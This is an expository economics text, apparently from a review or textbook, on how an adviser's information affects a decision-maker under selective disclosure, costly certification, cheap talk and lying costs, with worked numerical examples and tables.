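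In this simple model, giving the adviser evidence more often never hurts, whichever states the extra evidence comes from. An adviser with exact evidence can only prove the state or pass for someone with no evidence. An adviser with no evidence already appears to have none, so getting exact evidence only adds the ability to prove the state. The builder's licence is different because it lets him pass for someone with a good document.

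### When the adviser can show only one result

Lichtig and Weksler assume that the adviser can show all of its evidence. Often an adviser can show only some of it, as when a lobbyist has ten minutes with a minister or an advertisement quotes a single study. More evidence then gives the adviser more to choose from, but the decision-maker sees no more of it than before.

Suppose a project is equally likely to be good or bad. A good project passes a test with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.4. The adviser wants the project approved, runs n tests and can show one result, which will be a pass if there is one. The decision-maker knows n but can't tell which test the result came from, because the tests are interchangeable. The decision-maker wants to approve good projects and reject bad ones, and both mistakes are equally serious.

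Its best response is to approve after a pass and reject after a fail. It is right about a good project unless all n tests fail, and right about a bad project only if they all do. Its chance of being right is therefore

½ × (1 − 0.2ⁿ) + ½ × 0.6ⁿ

which is 70% with one test, 66% with two and 60.4% with three. As n grows, almost every project has a pass to show, and the decision-maker ends up with a coin toss.

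The decision-maker here is fully rational. It knows that a pass picked from three results is weak evidence, so it lowers its estimate that the project is good from 67% to 56%, but it can't work out what the results it wasn't shown were.

The loss in the example has two causes. One is that the adviser can show only one of the two results. If the adviser could show both, the decision-maker would infer from a single pass that the other test had failed, since an adviser with two passes would show them. The decision-maker would then approve only after seeing two passes, and would be right 74% of the time.

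The other is that the tests have no labels. Suppose they were numbered and the decision-maker expected to see test 1. An adviser who showed a pass from test 2 would reveal that test 1 had failed. The project would then have only a 40% chance of being good, so the decision-maker would reject it. The adviser would gain nothing by switching tests, and the decision-maker would be right 70% of the time, the same as with only one test.

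A rule that the adviser must show test 1 would have the same effect. In *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, Fishman and Hagerty (1990) modeled an adviser who can prove some of its information but not all of it. They found that limiting its choice of what to prove can make its disclosures more informative and improve decisions. Clinical trial registries apply a similar idea by asking researchers to name their main outcome before the trial starts.

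Even without labels or rules, some decision-makers would prefer an adviser with more tests. Suppose rejecting a good project costs 4 and approving a bad one costs 1. With one test, a failed project still has a 25% chance of being good, which is too high to justify rejecting it, so the decision-maker approves everything and loses 0.5 on average. With two tests, the adviser reports a fail only when both tests failed, and the chance that the project is good drops to 10%, low enough to reject it. The average loss falls to 0.4 because a fail is now stronger evidence, even though a pass is weaker evidence when the adviser can choose which result to show.

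The direction of the adviser's bias matters for the same reason. An adviser who wanted the project rejected would show a fail whenever it had one, so with two tests the decision-maker would see a pass only if both had passed. The decision-maker would then be right 74% of the time, the same as if it had seen both results.

### When picking the best score helps

When a test gives a score instead of a pass or fail, the best of many scores still varies with the state. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares a decision-maker who sees a random result with one who sees the highest of k results. It shows that which of them decides better depends on the shape of the noise.

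Suppose a project's true quality is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and each test score is that quality plus random noise. The decision-maker sees only the best score, knows how many scores the adviser chose from, and must guess the quality. The table shows the decision-maker's chance of guessing correctly with normal noise (a bell curve with standard deviation 1) and with exponential noise (which is always positive, has a mean of 1 and is occasionally very large), alongside the pass/fail example.

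| Results the adviser can pick from | Pass/fail | Normal noise | Exponential noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 69% | 82% |
| 2 | 66% | 73% | 73% |
| 3 | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| No limit | 50% | 100% | 68% |

With normal noise, the decision-maker gains when the adviser has more results to pick from, even though the decision-maker still sees only one. Picking the best result raises the score, which does no harm because the decision-maker can allow for that. It also changes how spread out the score is. Very high values are rare in a normal distribution, so the best of several scores tends to land in a narrow range. The best of three has a variance of 0.56, compared with 1 for a single score. Exponential noise produces very high values more often, and the best of three then has a variance of 1.36.

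Picking the best of k draws neither helps nor harms the decision-maker when the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, for which the probability that the noise is below e is F(e) = exp(−exp(−e)). The probability that all k draws are below e is F(e) to the power k, which equals F(e − log k), so selection shifts the noise distribution up by log k without changing its shape. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that for a single selected result, more selection always helps if log(−log F) is concave, as with normal noise, and always harms if it is convex, as with exponential noise. For the Gumbel it is a straight line, which is the boundary between the two cases. Their result covers a wide class of decisions in which higher actions suit higher states.

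The effect also depends on how the adviser selects the evidence. With normally distributed noise, the decision-maker gains from seeing the highest of k scores, but Di Tillio and colleagues show that they lose from seeing a score picked at random from those above a fixed cut-off.

The gains from selection depend on the decision-maker allowing for it. A decision-maker who mistook the best of three normally distributed scores for a random one would be right only 65% of the time, less often than with a single unselected score. This mistake may be common. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports an experiment based on an earlier version of this model. Participants playing the researcher selected results much as the theory predicts, but those judging the results departed significantly from its predictions.

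The decision-maker also needs to know which way the adviser leans, or it can't tell whether the score it sees is the best or the worst. Mezzetti (2020), in *Manipulative Disclosure*, shows that this uncertainty can cause problems even when nothing limits what the adviser can show. In his model, an adviser can report any range that contains the true state. One who knows the state is low and wants a higher action can report the same range as one who knows it is high and wants a lower action. The decision-maker compromises between the two, and some advisers get exactly the action they wanted.

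### Hiding results in a large dataset

An adviser that can show all its results can still mislead if the decision-maker doesn't know how many there are. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) studies advisers with so much data that chance hardly affects the overall proportions, so anyone who saw the complete dataset would know the true state. The adviser can drop any results, and the decision-maker sees how many remain but not how many there were originally.

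Suppose the pass rates are the same as in the earlier example and the adviser is equally likely to have 500 or 1,000 results. A bad project with 1,000 results has about 400 passes and 600 fails. If the adviser deletes 500 of the fails, 400 passes and 100 fails remain, which is what a good project with 500 results would produce.

A good project is worth 1 and a bad one 0, and the decision-maker chooses a number as close to the project's worth as it can. When it sees 400 passes and 100 fails, its best choice is 0.5. An adviser with 1,000 results from a good project can show 800 passes, which no bad project can match, so the decision-maker chooses 1. A bad project with 500 results has only 200 passes, so the decision-maker chooses 0. It is off by 0.5 in half of all cases, so its expected squared error is 0.125.

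If the adviser always had 500 results, the decision-maker could treat any missing result as a fail, so the adviser would have no reason to hide anything. The expected loss would be zero, as it would be if the adviser always had 1,000 results. The harm arises because the adviser sometimes has extra results and nobody else can tell when. Numbering the results would prevent this harm, because the decision-maker would notice the gaps.

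Gao finds the same winners and losers in the general case. Advisers with a good state and little data show everything and are still doubted, while those with a bad state and a lot of data gain by imitating them. Imitation increases as the decision-maker becomes less sure how much data the adviser has, and disappears as that uncertainty goes to zero. In the example, if the larger dataset had 900 results instead of 1,000, an adviser with a bad project would have only 360 passes and could not show the 400 needed.

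Gao studies a truth-leaning equilibrium that is also the best one for the decision-maker, so the harm doesn't come from assuming that the two sides settle on a bad one.

When there are more than two possible results, the adviser can't just keep the good ones and delete the rest. Suppose patients on a drug can get better, stay the same or suffer a side effect, and every effective dose causes some side effects. A report with no side effects would look like a report on a dose too low to work. Gao shows that such an adviser has to include enough of a given result to be convincing, but not too much.

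### When showing evidence is costly

Disclosure has been free in all of these examples, but a company may have to pay an auditor, spend months on an application or let its competitors see the results. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that such costs can stop unravelling even when everyone knows the adviser has evidence. These costs apply to disclosing true evidence, unlike a penalty for false reports.

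Suppose a firm's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the firm can pay c for a certificate that states its quality exactly. Buyers pay each firm the quality they expect it to have. If firms above some level x get certified, the rest have an average quality of x/2, so a firm at x gains x − x/2 from the certificate. The certificate is just worth buying when this gain equals c, so x = 2c. When c is 0.4, only firms with a quality above 0.8 get certified, and buyers can't tell the other 80% apart.

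Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, ask what kind of certificate would tell buyers the most. They measure this by the average squared error in the buyers' estimates. With a cost of 0.4, the exact certificate does worse than two vaguer ones:

| What the certificate states | Firms that apply | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quality | above 0.8 | 0.043 |
| "Pass" if quality is above 0.5 | above 0.5 | 0.021 |
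| "Pass" from 0.4 to 0.8, exact quality above that | above 0.4 | 0.011 |

A firm with a quality of 0.55 would not pay 0.4 for a certificate stating that quality, but it will pay 0.4 for one that puts it in a group averaging 0.75 when firms without a certificate average 0.25. With the group certificate, buyers learn less about the best firms but more about the rest. The last scheme, which Harbaugh and Rasmusen call "honors" grading, keeps exact certificates for firms that would have bought them anyway and adds a pass grade for those just below.

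Pass/fail grading beats exact grading in this example only if the cost is above about 0.31. At a cost of 0.1, the exact certificate leaves only the bottom fifth of firms unidentified, and a single pass mark would lose far more information than it added. Honors grading beats exact grading at any cost low enough for firms to apply.

Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that for any distribution of quality, some coarse scheme beats exact grading, and that the best scheme is always either pass/fail or honors. The proof starts from the best exact scheme and adds a narrow pass grade around its cut-off. This takes the best firms out of the uncertified group, which makes buyers' estimates noticeably more accurate. The pass grade also hides some differences between the firms that receive it, but if the band is narrow enough, this reduces accuracy by much less.

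If certifiers use coarse grades to attract applicants, such grades should be rare where certification is mandatory. Harbaugh and Rasmusen looked at environmental labels in OECD countries and found that only 5 of 174 voluntary labels gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five mandatory labels did. The pattern fits their theory, but there were only five mandatory labels, and labels may also be coarse because simple ones are easier for shoppers to read.

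Coarse standards can also discourage disclosure. Harbaugh and To (2017), in *False Modesty*, consider buyers who have some information of their own. If a standard is easy to meet, the weakest firms that meet it are the most eager to advertise the fact, so advertising can make a firm look bad and good firms may keep quiet. With sufficiently fine standards, every firm discloses.

In Harbaugh and Rasmusen's model, the firm always knows its exact quality and only the certificate is vague. In *Strategic Withholding and Imprecision in Asset Measurement*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Cianciaruso (2021) make the adviser itself less informed. A regulator decides how precisely a company will measure an asset. The manager sees only the result of that measurement, if there is one, and chooses whether to disclose it. As in the Dye model, investors don't know whether the manager has a result.

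They find that when disclosure is free, a less precise measurement can make managers withhold less but never improves decisions. In the earlier case, with a value between 0 and 1 and a 75% chance of having evidence, exact measurements gave a threshold of 0.333 and an expected loss of 0.0370. Suppose the measurement instead lumps together all values from 0.25 to 0.43. Managers now disclose values in that band and hide only those below 0.25, but the loss rises slightly to 0.0372. At the threshold, investors make the same estimate whether managers disclose or stay silent. Moving a few managers from silence to disclosure therefore doesn't help investors tell asset values apart, and the vaguer measurement loses some detail.

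A private cost of disclosure changes this. If disclosing costs the manager 0.3, exact measurements lead managers to hide everything below 0.698. Investors value an undisclosed asset at 0.398, so they badly undervalue one worth 0.65 whose manager stays silent to avoid the cost. If the measurement doesn't distinguish between values from 0.5 to 0.8, managers in that band can expect investors to value a disclosed asset at 0.65, just enough to cover the cost. Managers then hide only values below 0.5, and the expected loss falls from 0.046 to 0.040. Bertomeu and colleagues prove that some imprecision helps whenever disclosure has a private cost, however small, and also when disclosure brings the manager a private benefit.

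## If an adviser is free to lie, can a less informed one be more useful?

An adviser who can hide evidence but not fake it usually helps the decision-maker more when his evidence is better. Under cheap talk, an adviser can say anything, so she should believe him only when he has no reason to mislead her. Knowing more gives him more chances to mislead her, so she can do better, sometimes much better, with an adviser who knows less.

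### Why a biased adviser can report only intervals

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied an adviser who knows the state exactly but wants a somewhat different action from the decision-maker. In the most common version of their model, the state is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. As in the Dye model, the decision-maker chooses a number and loses the square of her error. The adviser wants the number to equal the state plus his bias, b, and loses the square of the number's distance from that point. Suppose b is 0.2, as it might be for a department that always wants a budget 0.2 above what the minister would think right.

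The department can't credibly report the exact state. If the minister believed every figure, a department that needed 0.5 would claim 0.7. If she subtracted 0.2 from every claim, it would claim 0.9.

A vaguer report can be credible. Suppose the adviser has two messages, which lead the decision-maker to choose y₁ or a higher number y₂. He prefers y₂ whenever the number he wants is above the midpoint between them. He therefore sends one message in all states below some cut-off a and the other in all states above it. At the cut-off he must be indifferent, so a + 0.2 is exactly halfway between y₁ and y₂. The decision-maker responds to each message with the middle of its interval, which is a/2 or (1 + a)/2. Therefore

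a + 0.2 = ½ × [ a/2 + (1 + a)/2 ]

and a = 0.1. The adviser can credibly say whether the state is above or below 0.1, and the decision-maker chooses 0.55 or 0.05.

The adviser can't support a third interval. Repeating the calculation at each cut-off shows that every interval must be longer than the one below it by 4b, which is 0.8 here. Argenziano, Severinov and Squintani (2011) call this rule the "arbitrage condition" in *Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission*. Two intervals of 0.1 and 0.9 fit between 0 and 1, but three would need a total length of more than 2.4. Once the bias reaches 0.25, even two don't fit, and the adviser can't convey anything.

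An interval of length L contributes L³/12 to the expected loss, so with two intervals of lengths 0.1 and 0.9 the loss is (0.1³ + 0.9³)/12, or 0.061, compared with 0.083 with no advice. Even in the best equilibrium, then, an adviser who knows everything removes only about a quarter of the decision-maker's loss, and in the babbling equilibrium he removes none.

Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria have this interval form for a much wider class of payoffs. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found and corrected mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, and confirmed the theorem.

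The adviser's lack of credibility hurts him too. Argenziano and colleagues show that in any equilibrium of this model, his expected loss equals the decision-maker's plus b². In the two-interval equilibrium, it is 0.101. Before learning the state, he would like to be believed more often, but once he learns it, he has an incentive to exaggerate.

### Why knowing less can make an adviser honest

Now suppose the adviser learns only whether the state is above or below 0.5. If the decision-maker believes him, she chooses 0.75 or 0.25. When he learns that the state is below 0.5, he estimates it at 0.25 on average and would like her to choose 0.45. He tells the truth because 0.45 is closer to 0.25 than to 0.75. When the state is above 0.5, he wants 0.95, so he also tells the truth. The decision-maker's expected loss is 0.021, about a third of her loss with the fully informed adviser.

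The limited adviser has the same bias, but he can't make the small exaggerations that tempted the informed one. His only possible lie moves the decision by 0.5, which is too far for someone who wants to move it by 0.2. An informed adviser who sees a state of 0.4 wants a decision of 0.6, so he would gain by claiming that the state is above 0.5. The limited adviser can't identify that case, so he has to make one choice for all the states below 0.5, and in most of them the lie would hurt him.

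An adviser with bias b won't exaggerate if the decision-maker's possible responses are at least 2b apart, which here is 0.4. Telling the adviser which third of the range contains the state would fail, because the responses would be only 0.33 apart. Dividing the range at 0.2 and 0.8 instead gives responses of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, which are exactly 0.4 apart, and reduces the loss to 0.019. No other division into intervals does better. With these cuts, the adviser is indifferent between telling the truth and exaggerating, but cuts at 0.199 and 0.801 make him strictly prefer the truth and barely change the loss.

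A decision-maker who can choose what her adviser learns can do at least as well as she would with a fully informed adviser. In any equilibrium with a fully informed adviser, she could replace him with one who learns only which message he would have sent. The first adviser was willing to send that message in every state where he sent it, so the second is willing to send it on average across those states. The decision-maker gets the same payoff, and a better choice of what the adviser learns may raise it.

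But not every kind of ignorance helps. In Argenziano and colleagues' model, the adviser learns about the state by running trials, each of which succeeds with a probability equal to the state. For example, the state could be the share of customers who would like a new product, and the adviser could ask a few of them. He reports the number of successes honestly if b(n + 2) is at most ½, where b is his bias and n is the number of trials. With a bias of 0.1, he is honest after asking three customers but not after asking four. The table gives the decision-maker's expected loss in the best equilibrium.

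| Customers asked | What the adviser can credibly report | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | 0.083 |
| 1 | exact number who like it | 0.056 |
| 2 | exact number | 0.042 |
| 3 | exact number | 0.033 |
| 4 | 0–1 or 2–4 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 0, 1–2 or 3–5 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 0–1 or 2–6 | 0.044 |
| No limit | share above or below 0.3 | 0.031 |

If the adviser has asked three customers, each extra success raises the estimate by 0.2, so claiming one more than the truth would push the estimate too far above the one he wants. If he has asked four, each extra success raises it by only 0.17, and he would claim one more than the truth if he could. The decision-maker would therefore be better off if the adviser had asked only three customers.

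Still, in this table she does best with the adviser who knows everything, though by a very small margin. Asking only a few customers is a poor way to limit what he knows, because it also makes his information noisy. If he knew only which fifth of the range contained the true share, he would report it honestly and her loss would be just 0.003.

Fischer and Stocken (2001), in *Imperfect Information and Credible Communication*, found that a better informed adviser doesn't always communicate better information. In their model, the decision-maker learns most when the adviser is imperfectly informed. They suggest that this applies to analysts who advise investors on what a company is worth, so investors may learn less from an analyst with better data.

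### Should the decision-maker let the adviser decide?

When the adviser's messages lose so much information, the decision-maker could let him decide instead. With a bias of 0.2, he would always choose a number 0.2 too high, so her expected loss would be 0.2², or 0.04, compared with 0.061 if she listens to him and decides herself. Wouter Dessein argued in 2002 that delegating to a perfectly informed expert is better than communication as long as the two sides' preferences are not too far apart.

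Ivanov (2010), in *Informational control and organizational design*, found that this ranking reverses if the decision-maker can limit how precise the adviser's information is, even though she doesn't see that information herself. The table compares the options for four levels of bias. In the third column, the adviser learns only which interval the state is in, with the intervals chosen to suit the decision-maker.

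| Bias | Informed adviser reports | Limited adviser reports | Informed adviser decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0008 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0033 | 0.0100 |
| 0.2 | 0.0608 | 0.0193 | 0.0400 |
| 0.3 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 |

For the first three levels of bias, the limited adviser is the best option and the informed adviser's report is the worst. At a bias of 0.3, no adviser can credibly say anything, however little he knows, because two messages can't produce responses 0.6 apart. Letting an adviser decide would also be worse than having no adviser at that level.

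The decision-maker could also let the informed adviser decide within limits. If his bias is 0.2, her best limit is a ceiling of 0.8 on his decision, which stops him from overshooting in the highest states and cuts her loss from 0.04 to 0.029. That is still more than the 0.019 she loses with a less informed adviser. Ivanov shows that controlling information and delegating can be complements or substitutes, depending on how far the decision-maker can restrict the adviser's choices.

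### When there are only two actions

Before Crawford and Sobel's paper appeared, economists knew that better information could do harm. In a 1980 discussion paper, published in a journal only in 2007, Green and Stokey analyzed an adviser and a decision-maker. They found that better information may not improve welfare and gave conditions under which it does.

*Statistical Decision Theory Requiring Incentives for Information Transfer* (Green, 1982) has a small example that we can retell with a surgeon. A patient is equally likely to need an operation or not. If she needs it, operating is worth 2 to her and 4 to the surgeon. If she doesn't, leaving her alone is worth 4 to her and 2 to the surgeon. The wrong choice is worth nothing to either.

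The surgeon has a test that puts the chance that the patient needs the operation at either 75% or 25%, and each result is equally likely. Both want the operation at 75% and not at 25%, so he reports honestly, and her average payoff is 2.25. A better test splits the 25% result into 50% and 0%. At 50% the surgeon wants to operate and the patient doesn't want him to. He now recommends the operation at both 75% and 50%, and if she follows his advice her average payoff is only 2. She would get the same by never having the operation, so his advice no longer helps her.

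Green proves that the patient couldn't solve this problem by committing in advance to a rule for responding to the surgeon. With two states and two actions, her best rule is always either to ignore him or to give him exactly what he wants. But Green proves that if the old and new tests each have only two possible results, better information can't hurt a decision-maker who can commit. A sharper two-result test makes both results more conclusive, so an adviser who was honest before has no new reason to lie. In the surgeon's case, the harm came from a third result, between the other two, on which he and the patient disagreed.

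Better information may also hurt the adviser. In a comment published with Green's paper, Andrew Postlewaite gives an example in which the two sides agree on the best action as long as the adviser can't tell certain states apart. Once he can, one side gains from that action at the other's expense, so they have to settle for actions that both like less.

*Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2024) illustrates this with the sale of a work of art. The work is equally likely to be an original, a good fake that is almost impossible to detect, or a bad fake that an expert would spot. The buyer gains 1 from buying an original and loses 5 from buying a fake. The seller gains 1 from selling an original or a good fake, but loses 5 from selling a bad fake because that would probably damage her reputation.

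If the seller can tell originals, good fakes and bad fakes apart, she will call a good fake an original. When she says a work is an original, the buyer is equally likely to gain 1 or lose 5 by buying it, so he never buys, and both get 0. If she knows only whether the work is a fake, she would lose 2 on average by selling a fake, so she admits when it is one. The buyer therefore trusts her when she says it is an original, and each of them gets 1/3 on average. The seller does better not knowing the quality of fakes.

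Arieli and colleagues prove that this kind of agreement holds generally when there are only two actions. If blurring a fully informed adviser's knowledge gives him a strictly higher payoff in the best equilibrium, the decision-maker doesn't lose. With two actions, the best equilibrium is always one in which the decision-maker either follows the adviser's wishes or ignores him. If she already follows a fully informed adviser, he gets the action he wants in every state, and blurring can't improve on that. So if blurring helps him, she must have ignored him before and now follows him. She could still ignore him, so following him can't be worse for her.

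A less informed adviser isn't always more useful, as the A/B/C example shows. Both sides want the decision-maker to act in state A and not in C, but in B only the adviser wants her to act. With an adviser who knows nothing, she gets 0. The coarse adviser learns only whether the state is A. Whatever he learns, he and the decision-maker want the same action, so he reports honestly and both get 0.4.

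The fine adviser, who learns the exact state, wants her to act in both A and B, so in either state he sends whichever message makes her most likely to act. She therefore has to treat the two states alike. Acting in both gives her 0.1, and no equilibrium gives her more. When the adviser had to prove his claims, a tiny reward for disclosure raised this to 0.4, but under cheap talk an adviser in B can say that the state is A.

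| Adviser | Decision-maker's payoff | Adviser's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 0 | 0 |
| Coarse | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Fine | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Unlike the art seller, this adviser would rather know everything, and the decision-maker gains from the coarse adviser only at the adviser's expense. These payoffs are from the best equilibrium for each adviser. Babbling is always an equilibrium under cheap talk, so all three advisers are equally useless if each is judged by his worst equilibrium.

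Lumping B and C together works because the adviser fears C enough to be honest about B. Suppose he lost only 0.5 from acting in C, instead of 2. The coarse adviser would then gain from acting whatever he learned, so his advice would be worthless, while the fine adviser would still be worth 0.1. The decision-maker would do best with an adviser who is told "don't act" always in C and half the time in B, and "act" otherwise. When he is told "don't act", his possible loss in C just offsets his possible gain in B, so he passes the signal on, and she gets 0.25. Arieli and colleagues give a fast algorithm for finding the best way to limit an adviser's information in any problem with two actions.

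### When a better informed adviser does no harm

In all of these examples, the adviser's preferred action depends on the state. If he has transparent motives, meaning he cares only about which action is taken, the guarantee from *A More Informed Sender Benefits the Receiver* applies, and the decision-maker is never worse off when the adviser learns more.

An adviser with transparent motives must get the same expected payoff from every message he sends in equilibrium, because if one message gave him a higher payoff than another, he would never send the other. He is therefore willing to send any of these messages, whatever he knows. Suppose he now becomes better informed in Blackwell's sense. He can add noise to his new knowledge to recreate what he knew before, and then choose his message as he used to. The decision-maker would learn what she learned before and respond in the same way, so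 the old equilibrium is still possible, and there may also be better ones.

For example, suppose a salesman earns the same commission on two products and nothing if the customer leaves. The right product is worth 1 to her and the wrong one costs her 1. If he can identify the right product three times in four, honest advice is worth 0.5 to her. If he becomes certain which is right, he could deliberately recommend the wrong one a quarter of the time, which would again give her 0.5. He could also recommend the right one every time, which would give her 1 and earn him the same commission.

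This argument fails when the adviser's preferences depend on the state, because he is no longer indifferent. Suppose an informed adviser has a bias of 0.2 and the state is 0.4. To imitate someone who knows only whether the state is above 0.5, he would have to say "below". But he wants the decision-maker to choose 0.6, so he strictly prefers to say "above". The note containing the proof adds that better information doesn't generally help the decision-maker in cheap talk or costly signalling.

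The theorem is weaker than it might seem. Under cheap talk, if the adviser always wants the highest possible number, like the job applicant who wanted the highest salary, every message must lead to the same number. He can't convey anything, and extra knowledge does no harm only because it has no effect.

Aybas and Callander (2024), in *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, describe a different situation, in which a fully informed adviser can give precise advice. In Crawford and Sobel's model, a decision-maker who learned which number the adviser wanted could subtract 0.2 to find her own best choice, so he can't tell her. A patient can't correct a doctor's recommendation this way, because even if she knows that the doctor favours one treatment slightly too much, she doesn't know which other treatment would suit her better.

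Aybas and Callander model this by letting the outcome vary from one action to the next along a random path that only the expert knows. The expert recommends her favourite action, and the decision-maker accepts it because any other action is too risky. The expert gets the action she would choose if she had full authority, so she has no reason to lie. With a bias of 0.2 and squared-error loss, the decision-maker loses 0.04, the same as when an informed adviser decides in the earlier model. This equilibrium does not hold if the recommendation reveals too much about the other actions.

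### Can the decision-maker rely on the adviser's ignorance?

A decision-maker may be unable to limit what her adviser knows. A surgeon can't forget how to read a scan, and an adviser may need detailed knowledge for other parts of the job. If she asks him not to look at something, she still needs to know that he hasn't.

Suppose the decision maker believes that an adviser with a bias of 0.2 knows only whether the state is above 0.5, but he secretly learns it exactly. He then says "above" whenever the state is over 0.3. His expected loss falls from 0.061 to 0.041, while hers rises from 0.021 to 0.041. If looking takes no effort and she can't detect it, he will look, and she should expect him to. They are then back in the equilibrium with a cut at 0.1, where she loses 0.061 and he loses 0.101. She therefore can't rely on a promise not to look, even though both of them would gain if he could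 be held to it.

She doesn't need to be certain that the adviser hasn't looked. With two messages, an adviser who hasn't looked will stay honest as long as she thinks the chance that he has is at most about 43%. Above that, she discounts the message "above 0.5" so heavily that even an adviser who knows only that the state is low would gain by sending it.

She also needs to know roughly how biased he is. Cuts at 0.2 and 0.8 are ideal for a bias of 0.2, but if the bias is 0.22, the adviser will report the middle interval when he sees the lowest, and the highest when he sees the middle. If she takes his reports at face value, her expected loss is 0.147, far worse than with no advice. If she is right about the bias, using a single cut at 0.5 instead raises her expected loss by only about 0.002, and it keeps the adviser honest for any bias up to 0.25 in either direction.

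An adviser will sometimes choose to limit what he learns. Lyu and Suen (2022), in *Information Design in Cheap Talk*, study one who publicly commits to what he will investigate, privately sees the result, and can then say anything about it. They find that whether he can convey anything depends more on how each side's payoffs change with the state than on whether the two sides rank the actions the same way in each state. The art seller would gladly commit to not examining fakes. The adviser in the A/B/C example would refuse to give up the ability to tell B from C, because it raises his payoff from 0.4 to 0.7. The cost of learning can also limit what an adviser knows on its own, and in the model of Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, an adviser who pays for information passes on everything he learns.

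A decision-maker who can't limit what the adviser knows may be able to limit what she hears. Whitmeyer (2019), in *Bayesian Elicitation*, shows that if she makes herself less able to observe the adviser's message, he may reveal more because he worries less about how she will use it. Under broad conditions, this works as well as committing in advance to a rule for responding to him. *Noisy talk* finds that in the uniform model with squared-error loss, a little random error in communication can help at almost every level of bias.

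For example, suppose an informed adviser with a bias of 0.2 sends "low" or "high", but one "high" message in twenty reaches the decision-maker as "low". Because she now sometimes receives "low" when the state is high, she responds to it with a higher number, 0.18 instead of 0.05. This makes the adviser more willing to send "low", so his cut-off rises from 0.1 to 0.19. Her expected loss falls from 0.061 to 0.053, even though some messages now mislead her. She would gain much more from an adviser who knew only which half of the range the state was in, but then she would have to control or check what he knows.

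## What changes when false reports cost the adviser something?

Under cheap talk, advisers can lie without penalty, and under verifiable disclosure they cannot lie at all. Most advisers can lie but have some reason not to. A surgeon who invents a diagnosis may face a lawsuit, a manager who inflates profits has to spend time altering the accounts, and many people dislike lying even when nobody can check. These deterrents apply to false reports, unlike the certificate fees discussed earlier, which apply to true ones. How much harm an adviser's extra knowledge can do depends on how strong the deterrents are.

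### A fixed penalty

In the A/B/C example, suppose an adviser loses k if he claims that the state is A when he knows it isn't. The fine adviser, who learns the exact state, gains 1 if the decision-maker acts in B. If k is below 1, he still claims A when the state is B, and she acts on the claim and gets 0.1, as under cheap talk. If k is above 1, he would lose more than he gains, so he doesn't make the false claim, and she acts only in A and gets 0.4. The coarse adviser, who learns only whether the state is A, is honest even without a penalty, so she always gets 0.4 with him. The fine adviser's extra knowledge therefore lowers her payoff by 0.3 when k is below 1 and doesn't change it when k is above 1.

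A penalty slightly too small to stop the adviser from lying hurts him without helping the decision maker. With a penalty of k = 0.9, he still lies in B, and his expected payoff falls from 0.7 to 0.43 while hers stays at 0.1. If the penalty is a fine and audits catch only one lie in five, the fine has to be more than 5 to stop him.

A penalty can also reverse the ranking of the two advisers. Suppose the adviser loses 0.5 instead of 2 from acting in C. The table gives the decision-maker's payoff.

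| Penalty for falsely claiming A | Coarse adviser | Fine adviser |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.25 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 to 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| above 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

When the coarse adviser learns that the state isn't A, his expected gain from a successful lie is the average of +1 in B and −0.5 in C, or 0.25. The fine adviser gains 1 in B. Because an average can't exceed the largest number in it, a fixed penalty that keeps the fine adviser honest in every state also keeps the coarse one honest, but a penalty that is enough for the coarse adviser may not be enough for the fine one.

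A penalty for lying doesn't apply to silence, so however large k is, the fine adviser can still stay silent in both A and B. This matches the worse equilibrium under disclosure and gives the decision-maker 0.1. When k is above 1, a tiny reward for stating the truth removes this equilibrium, as it does under disclosure.

### When bigger lies cost more

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a penalty for false reports to Crawford and Sobel's model. In its main example, the adviser names a number between 0 and 1 and loses k times the squared distance between that number and the true state. He wants the decision to exceed the state by his bias, b.

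With a bias of 0.2 and k = 0.25, an adviser who sees a state of 0.2 claims 0.64 in equilibrium. The decision-maker knows how much advisers exaggerate, so she infers the true state and chooses 0.2. The adviser pays for a lie that doesn't mislead her, but telling the truth would leave him worse off, because she would take a claim of 0.2 to mean a state of about 0.02 and choose accordingly.

Each adviser has to exaggerate to distinguish himself from those in lower states, and advisers in high enough states have no higher claim left to make. With these numbers, every adviser in a state above 0.37 claims 1, and the decision-maker responds with 0.68. Kartik shows that however high the cost of lying, some advisers in the highest states all make the same claim, though this group shrinks as the cost rises. If the state has no upper limit, advisers in different states can all make different claims.

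Lying costs also help a less informed adviser stay honest. Suppose he knows only which interval contains the state and reports it by naming its midpoint. He won't exaggerate if the possible responses are at least 2b/(1 + k) apart, compared with 2b under cheap talk. With b = 0.2 and k = 0.25, the required distance falls from 0.4 to 0.32, so he can now credibly report which third of the range the state is in.

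The table compares the decision-maker's expected loss when the adviser is fully informed with the loss when he knows only the interval. The intervals are the best ones he would report honestly.

| Cost of lying (k) | Fully informed adviser | Adviser who knows only the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0608 | 0.0193 |
| 0.25 | 0.0212 | 0.0093 |
| 0.5 | 0.0078 | 0.0093 |
| 1 | 0.0017 | 0.0033 |

When the penalty for lying, k, is small, the decision-maker prefers the less informed adviser. When k is 0.5 or higher, she prefers the fully informed one, because he then reveals most of what he knows, and the less informed adviser can't report details he never learned.

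Even a small cost of lying can make advice useful. With a bias of 0.3, a fully informed adviser who can lie freely conveys nothing, but he conveys something once k exceeds 0.05. Kartik's calculations also show that when k is at least 0.25, listening to the adviser is better than letting him decide, whatever his bias. With a bias of 0.2, letting him decide would give the decision-maker a loss of 0.04, about twice the 0.0212 in the table.

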